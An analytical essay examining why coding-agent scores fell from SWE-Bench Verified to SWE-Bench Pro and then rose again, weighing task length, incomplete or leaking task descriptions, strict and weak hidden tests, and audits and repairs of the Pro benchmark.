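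A rough calculation can test whether task length could explain both the low scores of 2025 and the high ones of 2026. It assumes that all Pro tasks are equally long and estimates that length from GPT-5's horizon and score. It then uses the length to predict the score of GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of one 40-hour week. GPT-5 has two scores on Pro, 23.3% in the original paper and 36.3% in the later run with looser limits.

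| Odds of success after each doubling of length | GPT-5's score on Pro | Implied length of Pro tasks | Predicted score for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% of what they were (GPT-5's slope) | 23.3% | 9.9 hours | 76% |
| 57% of what they were (GPT-5's slope) | 36.3% | 4.6 hours | 85% |
| A third of what they were | 23.3% | 4.8 hours | 97% |
| A third of what they were | 36.3% | 3.3 hours | 98% |

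GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the repaired tasks. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, task length alone can't explain a score that high. The remaining 12 to 21 points would have to come from other changes, such as the repairs to the tasks or memorisation of fixes that predate the newer models.

With the steeper slope, the two scores are consistent. I chose that slope to see how steep it would have to be for length alone to explain both scores, so the match is not evidence for it. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises faster beyond 30 minutes, which makes a steeper slope plausible for tasks of several hours. The near-perfect scores of 2026 are therefore compatible with a large effect of length in 2025.

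The size of that effect depends on how long Pro's tasks take people. If a typical task takes three hours, the two slopes predict that GPT-5 would score 39% to 45%, which is 25 to 31 points below 70%. If it takes six hours, the predicted score is 18% to 31%, or 39 to 52 points below. If it takes only one hour, GPT-5 should have scored at least 66%, and length would explain almost none of the drop.

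With looser limits, GPT-5 scored only about 34 points below 70%. If Pro's tasks take engineers three or four hours, their length would be enough to explain most of that gap. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and tests designed to be fair, so incomplete descriptions or faulty tests in the original Pro could have caused part of the gap instead. The calculation depends heavily on how long Pro's tasks take, which is still a guess, so timing engineers on a random sample of them would narrow the range considerably.

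## What happens when the task description leaves things out?

A task description can be incomplete in two ways, which affect scores differently. A competent engineer could work out some missing details from the code. For example, the issue about kernS didn't name the file to edit, but its import line showed where to look.

Agents cannot work out other details, because they exist only in the hidden tests. In a talk on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), the lead researcher, Henry Ehrenberg, gave an example from Harbor, a program for running AI benchmarks. Harbor recognises a task with several stages by a directory called `steps`. The developer who added this feature could just as well have called it `phases`. A test that checks for `steps` would fail another developer's working version, however carefully that developer had read the existing code.

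Recoverable gaps make tasks harder, so agents truly solve fewer of them, while unrecoverable gaps raise the false-negative rate in grading. Users also leave out things that are in neither the code nor the tests, such as what they want the program to do in an unusual case. An agent could ask about these, but most benchmarks don't let it.

### Pro gives agents more information than Verified

SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements and function names to its task descriptions, so agents get more information than they do from the issues in SWE-Bench Verified. Incomplete descriptions therefore probably don't explain the low scores on Pro.

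In a later version of their paper, Deng and colleagues measured how much the additions matter by running two models on the public set with only the problem statement, under the original tight limits. Both models' scores fell by about two-thirds. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Without the additions, scores would have dropped by more than 60 points from Verified to Pro instead of nearly 50, so the other causes must lower scores by more than the observed drop.

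In the Open Library task, for example, the requirements specify that the program should fall back on Google Books only if a request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`, which an engineer would be unlikely to guess. They also call for adding `google_books` to a list of accepted sources, which an engineer who had read the import code would probably have done anyway.

Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to false negatives. They argue that without the names and values that the tests check, agents write more varied solutions, and the tests reject the ones that differ from the original. If this explained the whole loss, the tests would have to reject about two-thirds of the correct solutions that had passed when the agents had the full text. That is conceivable for new features, where a test calls a function by name.

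But a list of requirements also breaks a large change into parts, names the files and mentions special cases, so agents may have written worse code without it. Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the function names together and graded both runs with the same tests, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Grading the same patches by how the program behaves, as Bisharat and colleagues did for TLA+, would show how many of the rejected solutions were correct.

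Deng and colleagues also write that agents should be able to solve the tasks from the problem statement alone. Pass rates of 8% make that hard to believe, at least with these tests.

### Repairing the instructions

Even Pro's long descriptions left out details that the tests required. For the repaired version of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues added many of the missing details but changed none of the reference patches and almost none of the hidden tests. Comparing their results before and after the repair is therefore close to an ablation of the instructions.

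One repaired task comes from Vuls, an open-source program that looks for known security holes in installed software. The agent had to make Vuls list the applications on a Mac. In the hidden test, an application is located at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` and its name can't be read from the usual fields. The test passes only if Vuls reports the name as `Sample`, because the reference patch takes the directory name and removes the `.app` ending.

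The original instructions asked the agent to keep names exactly as the system returned them, trimming only whitespace, and didn't mention removing the `.app` extension. Some agents therefore reported `Sample.app`, others passed on an error text, and every run failed. An engineer might have guessed that the extension should be removed, since macOS usually hides it from users, but removing it would have gone against the instructions.

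The repaired instructions state that the program should fall back to the directory's name without `.app`, and that unreadable fields must be empty. With these instructions and the same test, all five systems in the published comparison solved the task.

Dan and colleagues summarise the results for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they had run on the original benchmark failed the same 18 of these tasks. After the repairs, all frontier systems solved the same 15. It isn't clear whether all 15 were among the 18, but at least six must have been.

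Better models probably don't explain the whole change, because the runs on the original tasks already included Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which was also the best system on the repaired version. But Dan and colleagues also repaired the grading software and blocked internet access, so the new text may not be the only reason some of the 15 succeeded. The explanation is clear for the Vuls task, because the agents had failed on the same detail that the repair supplied.

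The effect on the benchmark score is small for these 27 tasks. An agent that went from failing all 18 to solving them all would gain 2.5 points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. But more tasks are affected than these, since Dan and colleagues list an unstated test requirement as the main defect in 141 of the 731.

That count gives a rough upper limit on how much missing details lowered the 2025 models' scores. If GPT-5 failed all 141 tasks because of missing details, its 23.3% on the whole set means it solved 28.9% of the other 590. Complete instructions would then have raised its overall score to that level, a gain of less than six points, if the 141 were no harder than the rest. The true gain is probably smaller. When Dan and colleagues searched strong agents' failed runs for faults in the tasks, they flagged only 54 tasks for any kind of defect, so agents must often have guessed the unstated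 details correctly.

### Checking that the new text is enough

The person who repairs an instruction has usually seen the tests and the reference patch, so they can easily overlook what the text still leaves out. Dan and colleagues checked for this with blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

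A contracted engineer provides a better check than a trial run by a model, which another group used in its own repair of Pro, because the engineer is much less likely to remember the original fix. A model may have memorised it and pass even though the task description is incomplete.

Even if one engineer passes, another sensible reading of the text could still fail. If half of all competent engineers would choose the name that the test expects, a check with one engineer has an even chance of missing the gap. The check also doesn't detect instructions that are too helpful, since an engineer who is told exactly what to write will pass easily.

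### Instructions that give the solution away

Dan and colleagues found the opposite fault in 22 tasks, whose instructions contained details of the solution or the tests. In one task involving Tutanota, an encrypted email service, the instructions were to change the error handling around the `aes256Decrypt` call in the function `decrypt`. An agent that followed them didn't need to find the source of the error.

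The repaired text describes only the behaviour. When the encryption library raises an error, the application must turn it into its own error. The part that stores login details then converts that error into a message that the key is no longer valid. The agent now has to find where in the code to make the change.

If all 22 leaks had turned failures into successes, they would have raised a score on Pro by three points. They can't have hidden much of the effect of missing details, because they are far fewer than the 141 tasks with unstated requirements. Leaks also occur on the older benchmark, where some issues contain their own solution.

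A complete description can be hard to distinguish from one that leaks the solution. The engineers' rule was that the instructions must state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch achieves it. Even with this rule, they often disagreed with the automated audits. They rejected 45 of the tasks' flags as unfounded, including 26 for alleged leaks. When a test checks the name of an internal function, no wording can satisfy the rule, because the instructions must give the name for the test to be fair, but the name is also part of the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks.

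### The same tasks in a user's words

People who use coding agents at work rarely write anything like Pro's instructions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) examined 718 opening requests from real coding-agent sessions. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with incidental details such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the tasks in Verified and Pro.

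Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already rewritten benchmark issues in the style of real chat requests in *Saving SWE-Bench*. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewriting changed both the wording and the amount of information, so it can't show which of the two matters.

Kim and colleagues took 381 tasks from Verified and Pro and had a language model sort the sentences of each description by type. For a bug, the types were the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else. For a new feature, they were the request, the motivation and anything else. The researchers could then assemble versions of the same task with more or less information, in formal or casual language, while keeping the reference patch the same.

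Seven models attempted tasks using the original descriptions and realistic versions, three times each, in the same simple scaffold. All seven solved fewer tasks with the realistic versions. Their scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

The next table shows what caused the loss, with averages for the four models that Kim and colleagues tested by removing one type of information after another.

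| Change to the description | Type of task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording, same information | Bug fix | 0.0 |
| Casual wording, same information | New feature | −1.8 |
| No reproduction steps, environment or extras | Bug fix | −1.8 |
| No desired behaviour | Bug fix | −8.0 |
| No motivation | New feature | −3.4 |

Leaving out the desired behaviour was the only change that clearly lowered scores for all four models. Leaving out the motivation clearly lowered them for one. Casual language made no reliable difference, so users don't need to write in the style of a formal bug report, but it helps to add a sentence about what the program should do instead.

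The steps that reproduce a bug mattered surprisingly little. An agent can often work them out by running the code, but it can't learn that way which of several possible behaviours the user wanted. Some of the eight points may also come from how solutions are graded, since a sentence about the desired behaviour can contain the exact value or message that a hidden test checks for.

The agents did little to make up for the missing information, taking only 1.8% more steps on the realistic versions than on the originals. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues disguised familiar repositories, their agents took roughly twice as many actions and regained most of the performance they had lost. A misunderstood request may not prompt an agent to keep looking the way failing to find a file does.

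None of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026, so the leading agents may lose more or less. The experiment also covers only the opening request. In a real session, a user who gets the wrong fix can explain what was wrong with it.

### Letting the agent ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, removed much more information and then gave the agents a chance to recover it. They had GPT-4o summarise all 500 issues in Verified so vaguely that an agent should not be able to solve them. On average, a summary kept only about 18% of the issue's words. One summary described a method failing on a certain kind of input but did not name the method.

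Each model worked under three conditions: with the full issue and the developers' discussion, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus permission to question a simulated user. A second model played the user. It had the full issue and a list of the files that needed changes, and had to reply that it didn't have the information if a question went beyond those.

In the example above, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing and learned it was `Header.fromstring`. Asking questions like this recovered much of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%. The older open models DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached only 59% and 54%.

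These results come from runs in which the model was required to ask questions. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and summarised issues and let the model decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summarised issues, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing on 81%. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model that scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary benchmark tasks, never asked a question, even when it was told that questions were critical to success. With a stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on only 18% of the summarised issues and asked needlessly on 3% of the full ones.

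Some models wasted questions on details they could have found themselves. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-v2 asked where the files were on about 30% of the tasks, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find.

The experiment may understate how much a vague request hurts performance, because the models could have memorised Verified's issues and fixes. One summary was about how Django interprets two-digit years. Without exploring much of the code, Qwen 3 Coder decided that the existing cutoff year was arbitrary and wrote a correct fix. It may have reasoned from its knowledge of internet standards, as its notes suggest, or remembered the task.

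*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests newer agents in longer exchanges, simulating whole programming sessions in which a user adds requirements along the way. With a neutral simulated user, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. With the benchmark's own simulated user, the exchanges were about twice as long, and the scores fell to 25.3% for GPT-5.5 and 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages are consistent with a set of 75 tasks. If so, the agents solved three and five fewer tasks, differences that could be chance.

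More conversation also creates new ways to fail. Besides never receiving some requirements, agents in *SWE-INTERACT* sometimes forgot requirements from earlier turns or broke working code while handling new requests.

Agents seem to be weakest at working out the details that hidden tests are most likely to check. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' runs with a verified list of what they should have established before writing code. The agents did best on the purpose and scope of the change. OpenAI's scaffold Codex, averaged over six models, covered 42% of the points about code structure and 42% about the meaning of data. Claude Code's weakest category was also code structure, at 54%.

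Much of this information is in the repository, so an agent doesn't always need a user to supply it. *CodeScout* (2026) adds a separate stage before the run, which expands the issue with relevant context from the code. In SWE-agent, this raised the number of Verified tasks solved from 114 to 125 for DeepSeek R1, from 194 to 209 for GPT-5-mini and from 183 to 207 for Qwen3 Coder, gains of 2 to 5 points. Telling the agents to expand the issue during the run, without the separate stage, lowered their scores by 1 to 5 points.

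### Short requests with tests that adapt

Benchmarks with fixed tests need long instructions, because the instructions have to include every name the tests use. Snorkel AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, tried to avoid this with Senior SWE-Bench, which it released in June 2026 with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half of them private, from 12 open-source projects. The tasks are based on code changes made in February 2026 or later, and some combine several pull requests. The instructions read like messages to a colleague. In one task, from a database tool called Electric, the user complains that a backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the system, mentions when it seems to start, and asks the agent to find the cause. That message is 549 characters long, compared with 6,008 for the full text of Pro's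 Google Books task, as reproduced on the website of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*.

For bugs, tests written in advance can check the program's behaviour from outside. For new features, a second agent adapts the tests to each solution:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to test but leaves the names and the design open.
2. After the coding agent has submitted its patch, a validation agent reads the patch and the recipe and writes test scripts that fit this particular solution.
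3. A language model reviews the scripts and can send them back for revision, or discard the trial if they are invalid.
4. The final scripts run like ordinary tests, with no model involved.

A short request leaves a lot unsaid, so the designers also had to decide what the tests could fairly demand. Snorkel AI allows tests to require the behaviour that the request describes. They can also require established practices in the codebase that affect how the program works, such as using the existing login system, and general good practice with no reasonable alternative, such as splitting a response that could contain 20 million items into pages. They can't require a particular directory name, which falls under none of these categories. These rules apply the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable gaps.

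Models score much lower on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* than on Pro. Its leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 passing all the correctness tests in 62.1% of its runs as of November 2026, compared with 99.4% on the repaired Pro. Kimi K3 allows a closer comparison because it ran in mini-SWE-agent at its maximum reasoning setting on both benchmarks. It solved 97.5% of the repaired Pro tasks and 40.4% of those in Senior SWE-Bench. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten points, far less than the 57-point drop. The site's main ranking also requires good code quality, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score on it, at 39.3%.

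Short requests can't explain the whole drop. The tasks are also newer, often larger and mostly from other repositories, and Snorkel AI chose the bugs because they had needed a lot of investigation.

Each task also has a "guided" version, which adds substantial hints without giving away the exact solution. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the missing information matters. In July 2026, Ehrenberg reported that on about half of the ordinary tasks, no agent had met both the correctness and the quality standard. With the hints, agents solved all but about five, so the extra information makes most of the tasks solvable. But the comparison counts tasks that any agent solved, not one agent's pass rate, so it doesn't show how many points the hints add to an agent's score. The hints may also spare the agents some hard thinking, as Pro's requirements do.

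The adaptive tests can also produce wrong grades. To check them, Snorkel AI runs the validation agent three times on the reference patch, which must pass every time, and three times on an empty patch, which must fail every time. These checks don't include a correct solution with a different design, although the tests are adapted to accept such solutions.

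## How much of the gap comes from tests that grade wrongly?

Even when the instructions are complete, hidden tests can fail a correct solution because they come from one developer's pull request. The developer wrote them to check one particular change and to warn colleagues who might later break it, and had no other fixes to consider. A benchmark then uses these tests to grade hundreds of other patches. They can reject a correct patch whose functions have different names, and accept a wrong patch that handles only the example in the bug report.

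Large tasks give strict tests more chances to reject a correct solution. Suppose a correct solution has a 3% chance of differing from the reference patch on each detail that the tests check. With five such details, 14% of correct solutions fail, and with 20 details, 46% fail. A small bug fix often has only one or two new tests, which a wrong patch can pass. This suggests that false negatives lower scores on a hard set like Pro and false positives raise them on an easier set like Verified, but the evidence only partly supports this because both benchmarks have both kinds of fault.

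### Strict tests in Verified

OpenAI chose the 138 Verified tasks in its February 2026 audit because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce a detail of the implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
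| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue is a request for these diagrams to show the types that programmers have written next to their variables. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent's patch produces correct diagrams without a function of that name, the import fails and the patch gets no credit.

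A sympy task shows how tests can check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. A developer fixed three separate issues with one function in a single pull request, but the task description includes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The tests themselves were reasonable, but the benchmark paired them with an incomplete description.

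The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a sample of failures can't show how common such flaws are in the whole benchmark. But the sample does limit how much they could have lowered o3's score. The model reliably solved the 362 tasks outside the sample, so their tests can't have rejected many of its correct solutions. If the engineers caught every serious flaw, strict tests lowered o3's score on Verified by at most about 16 points. A sample of failures also gives no information about wrong patches that passed.

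### The same method on both benchmarks

Strict tests widen the gap between Verified and Pro only to the extent that Pro has more of them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) applied the same method to both task sets. Two AI judges rated how far each task's tests went beyond its description, and a task counted as overspecified if both gave it a high rating. By this measure, 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro were overspecified.

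Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges against tasks that people had already audited. The judges caught 89% of the tasks with overspecified tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both kinds of error barely changes the results, which become about 22% for Verified and 36% for Pro.

A flagged task may still be solvable. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the excessive requirements, then re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Counting these as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, to the score of each of the top 30 leaderboard entries. Sixty tasks are 12% of 500, so these entries must be from Verified, which has 500 tasks. The average gain works out at about 44 tasks, or 9 points.

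If strict tests lower scores as much per flagged task on Pro as they do on Verified, an equally successful agent would lose between 13 and 14 points on Pro. Strict tests would then explain only about five points of the gap, because they also lower the Verified score by about nine. Even nine may be too high, since a loosened test can accept a patch that is wrong.

### OpenAI's audit of Pro

When OpenAI audited Pro's public set in July 2026, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored each repository, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before seeing the filter's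 analysis.

The agent review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall and retracted its recommendation of Pro as a result.

In one of the broken tasks, an agent has to write a book's table of contents as formatted text. The instructions specify the spacing character by character, and their examples begin with one space. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples fails.

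Outsiders can't check most of these judgements. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusion without listing the tasks it considers broken. Dan and colleagues also flagged exactly 200 of the same 731 tasks in their own audits, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many tasks are on both lists.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

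OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks were broken and reported a best score of 80.3% on the same tasks. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks, because passing only the others would have given it a score of about 70% at most.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests cover so little of the requested change that an incomplete solution can pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, while this was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of its tasks. The other broken tasks, 170 by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', have overly strict tests, incomplete descriptions or misleading instructions.

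If all 170 or 180 tasks whose flaws work against the agent had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, which is 587 solved tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of the flawed ones. This can happen because a strict test rejects only some correct solutions, and an agent may guess or remember the expected name.

Later scores further limit how many tasks could have been impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on the public set, failing about 74 tasks, so at most a tenth of the tasks were impossible for that model, regardless of how reviewers judged them. More may have been impossible for GPT-5 in 2025, which was less able to guess and less likely to have seen the fixes in training.

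### What the repair of Pro changed

Dan and colleagues went further than OpenAI and fixed the benchmark. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89. The other 251 changed only through improvements to the grading software that applied to every task. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
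| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Lower |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lower |
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | Lower |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Higher |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Mostly higher |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Little or none |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if they had edited any of its own files. For 223 tasks, the only such edits were to grading files. Many of these edits made the grading more reliable, which doesn't mean the grading had been wrong. For projects written in Go, for example, the old software ran all the tests in the repository and sometimes ran out of time or memory. The new version runs only the relevant tests.

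Other grading defects clearly made correct patches fail. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of required tests included a whole file instead of individual tests. A correct patch could fail because of a single unreliable test in that file, even one unrelated to the task.

Weak tests caused more task removals than any other defect, because the engineers did not write new tests to replace them. One removed task comes from Flipt, an open-source tool for switching software features on and off. The agent had to build a cache, which stores results for quick reuse, but the tests checked only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stored nothing would pass.

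One fix to the grader changed scores without any change in the agents' work. Another Flipt task asks for a new configuration setting, and any correct patch also updates an example configuration file. The hidden tests include their own edit to that file. The old grader could not combine the two edits, so it recorded a failure. The new grader restores the file before adding the tests, and the same patch passes.

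This conflict caused a combined 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open model, to fail regardless of how good their code was. If each model attempted each of the 731 tasks once, those runs were 3% of their attempts, and the conflict lowered their average score by up to three points.

On the repaired benchmark, the 11 systems in the main comparison scored between 87.2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 99.4% (Claude Opus 5). Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one of the strongest models, which is good evidence that the tasks are now fair. It also means agents of late 2026 can solve almost every Pro task that has a sound grader.

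The number of points lost to the defects in 2025 remains unclear because the models are newer and the test conditions also changed. Most of the Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, and every agent had 50 minutes per task instead of a $2 budget. The block on internet access could have lowered scores.

The choice of tasks also favours Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because Dan and colleagues looked for hidden defects in tasks that those two systems had failed. A task that Opus 5 failed was therefore more likely to be repaired or discarded than one that only a weaker model failed. The engineers' checks limit this bias, but it may account for some of the 99.4%.

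Claude Sonnet 5's scores on both versions allow a rough comparison. The model scored 63.2% on the original Pro, according to developers' figures compiled by Morph, and 93.2% on the repaired version. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to 72%. The other 21 points must come from the repairs, the new grader, or differences in scaffold and settings. Dan and colleagues do not report running Sonnet 5 on both versions under identical conditions, which would show how much the defects mattered.

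### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve, a startup, examined Pro's grading when it released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. It gives error figures of 8% for false positives and 25% for false negatives, while the technology news site VentureBeat reports 8.5% and 24%. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten combinations of model and settings attempt each task three times. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved the task, and Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the official grades.

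The 24% and 8.5% error figures that VentureBeat reports for Pro's tests must be shares of all trials, with 24% being correct solutions that failed and 8.5% wrong solutions that passed. VentureBeat's wording suggests instead that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, but then the overall error rate would lie between those two figures. The same article states that about a third of all grades were wrong, which matches their sum.

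On this reading, the share of solutions that were correct was 15.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed. The error rates in the grading formula are also higher than the published figures. For example, if half of the trials passed, 65.5% were correct, and the tests rejected 37% of the correct solutions and accepted 25% of the wrong ones.

False-positive rates this high can't have applied to the agents of 2025. If the tests passed 25% of wrong solutions, an agent that solved nothing would score 25%, which is more than GPT-5's original 23.3%. Stronger agents produce more plausible mistakes as well as more correct solutions, so the 15.5-point figure doesn't apply to earlier models.

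The estimate is also uncertain. The ten configurations made about 900 attempts on Pro, but these covered only 30 tasks. If each task's tests reject either nearly all correct solutions or almost none, the margin of error on the 24% is about 15 percentage points. The AI judge may also have been too lenient, in which case some of the solutions counted as false negatives were actually incorrect.

Datacurve has a commercial interest in making Pro look unreliable, and its summary contains at least one misleading claim, that the tasks in benchmarks like Pro are single-file changes. The average fix in Pro spans four files. But VentureBeat notes that the company has published its tasks, its evaluation software and the records of all runs, so others can check the audit. In one of the false negatives, the original developer had moved some code into a private helper function, which the tests imported.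 An agent that wrote the same logic directly where it was needed failed.

The same audit found 0.3% false positives and 1.1% false negatives for DeepSWE. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories. Its reference patches add 668 lines on average, more than five times as many as Pro's. Its instructions are less than half as long as Pro's. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%.

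Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. If the audit is right, false negatives can't explain this drop, because DeepSWE's tests rejected hardly any correct solutions. So large gaps between related benchmarks can remain even when the newer one has an accurate grader. False positives may have raised Haiku's score on Pro, but they probably don't account for most of its 39%.

### Wrong solutions that pass

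Strict tests drew attention because companies wanted to know why their models failed. To find false positives, someone has to check passing patches for faults.

SWE-bench and Verified run only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on three agents' passing patches from Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed some of these additional tests. Counting them as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

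The projects' own tests still miss many mistakes. In one sympy issue, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off raises an error about imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error and passes the tests, but sympy then also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

To find more such cases, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that pass on the reference patch and fail on the agent's patch, or the other way round. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because the issue did not specify what the program should do.

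From the 22 certain errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests raised scores by 6.2 points (in their abstract) or 6.4 points (in their introduction). The estimate would rise to 17.3 points if every patch that behaved differently were counted as wrong. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from patches that behaved differently but were not certain errors.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed the results by hand. They found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests. In an example from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case in which both inputs had gaps, so a patch that crashed when only one input had a gap still passed. They also found that the grading software often misread test results that ran over two lines. Correcting both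 problems lowered the leading agent's score on Verified from 55.0% to 53.6%.

In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about one in five, while the extra tests from UTBoost rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

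Some of those rejections are debatable. One task changes how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches did not. Those patches work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password was entered as a number, as it is in the new test. Whether that makes them wrong or just less careful is a matter of opinion.

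Agents often add a condition to bypass old code that the developer deleted. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on 34 Verified tasks in which deletion was a large part of the reference patch, adding a check that fails if a selected piece of old code is still there. Four recent models attempted each task once. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check.

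The patches were the same under both sets of tests, so the whole drop comes from stricter grading. But the task descriptions don't require deleting the old code, and Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a patch can keep it and still be correct. The tasks are also unusual by design. A 21.3-point drop on 34 tasks lowers a score on all 500 by only about 1.4 points.

| Study | How it found wrong patches on Verified | Passing patches rejected | Points lost |
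|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (UTBoost) | Extra tests and corrected reading of results | Seven from the leading agent | 1.4 for that agent |
| Wang and colleagues | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% | 4.5 on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimate from manual inspection | 11.0% | 6.2 or 6.4 on average |
| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | Tests aimed at plausible mistakes | 19.8% | 14.6 on average |
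| Ebrahimi and colleagues | A check for deleted code on 34 tasks | 33.7% | 21.3 on those tasks |

Accurate grading would plausibly lower the scores of the leading 2024 and 2025 agents on Verified by 5 to 15 points. A lower estimate would mean ignoring errors that the projects' own tests expose, while the drop could exceed 15 points only if nearly every difference from the reference patch counted as a mistake.

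Weak tests can widen the gap in percentage points even if they are equally common on both benchmarks. Suppose a fifth of the passing patches on each benchmark are wrong. Rejecting them would lower a score of 70% on Verified to 56%, and GPT-5's 23.3% on Pro to 18.6%. The gap would shrink from about 47 points to 37, because rejecting a fifth of the passing patches takes more points off a higher score.

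### The most that strict tests can explain

If 30% of Pro's tasks were impossible and the rest were no harder than those in Verified, an agent that solves 70% of the possible ones would score 49% on Pro. Impossible tasks would then explain 21 of the 47 points that GPT-5 lost, leaving 26 points with some other cause.

The effect is smaller when calculated from GPT-5's actual score. If GPT-5 solved none of the broken tasks, its 23.3% on the whole set corresponds to 33.3% on the sound tasks, so removing the broken ones would have raised its score by ten percentage points.

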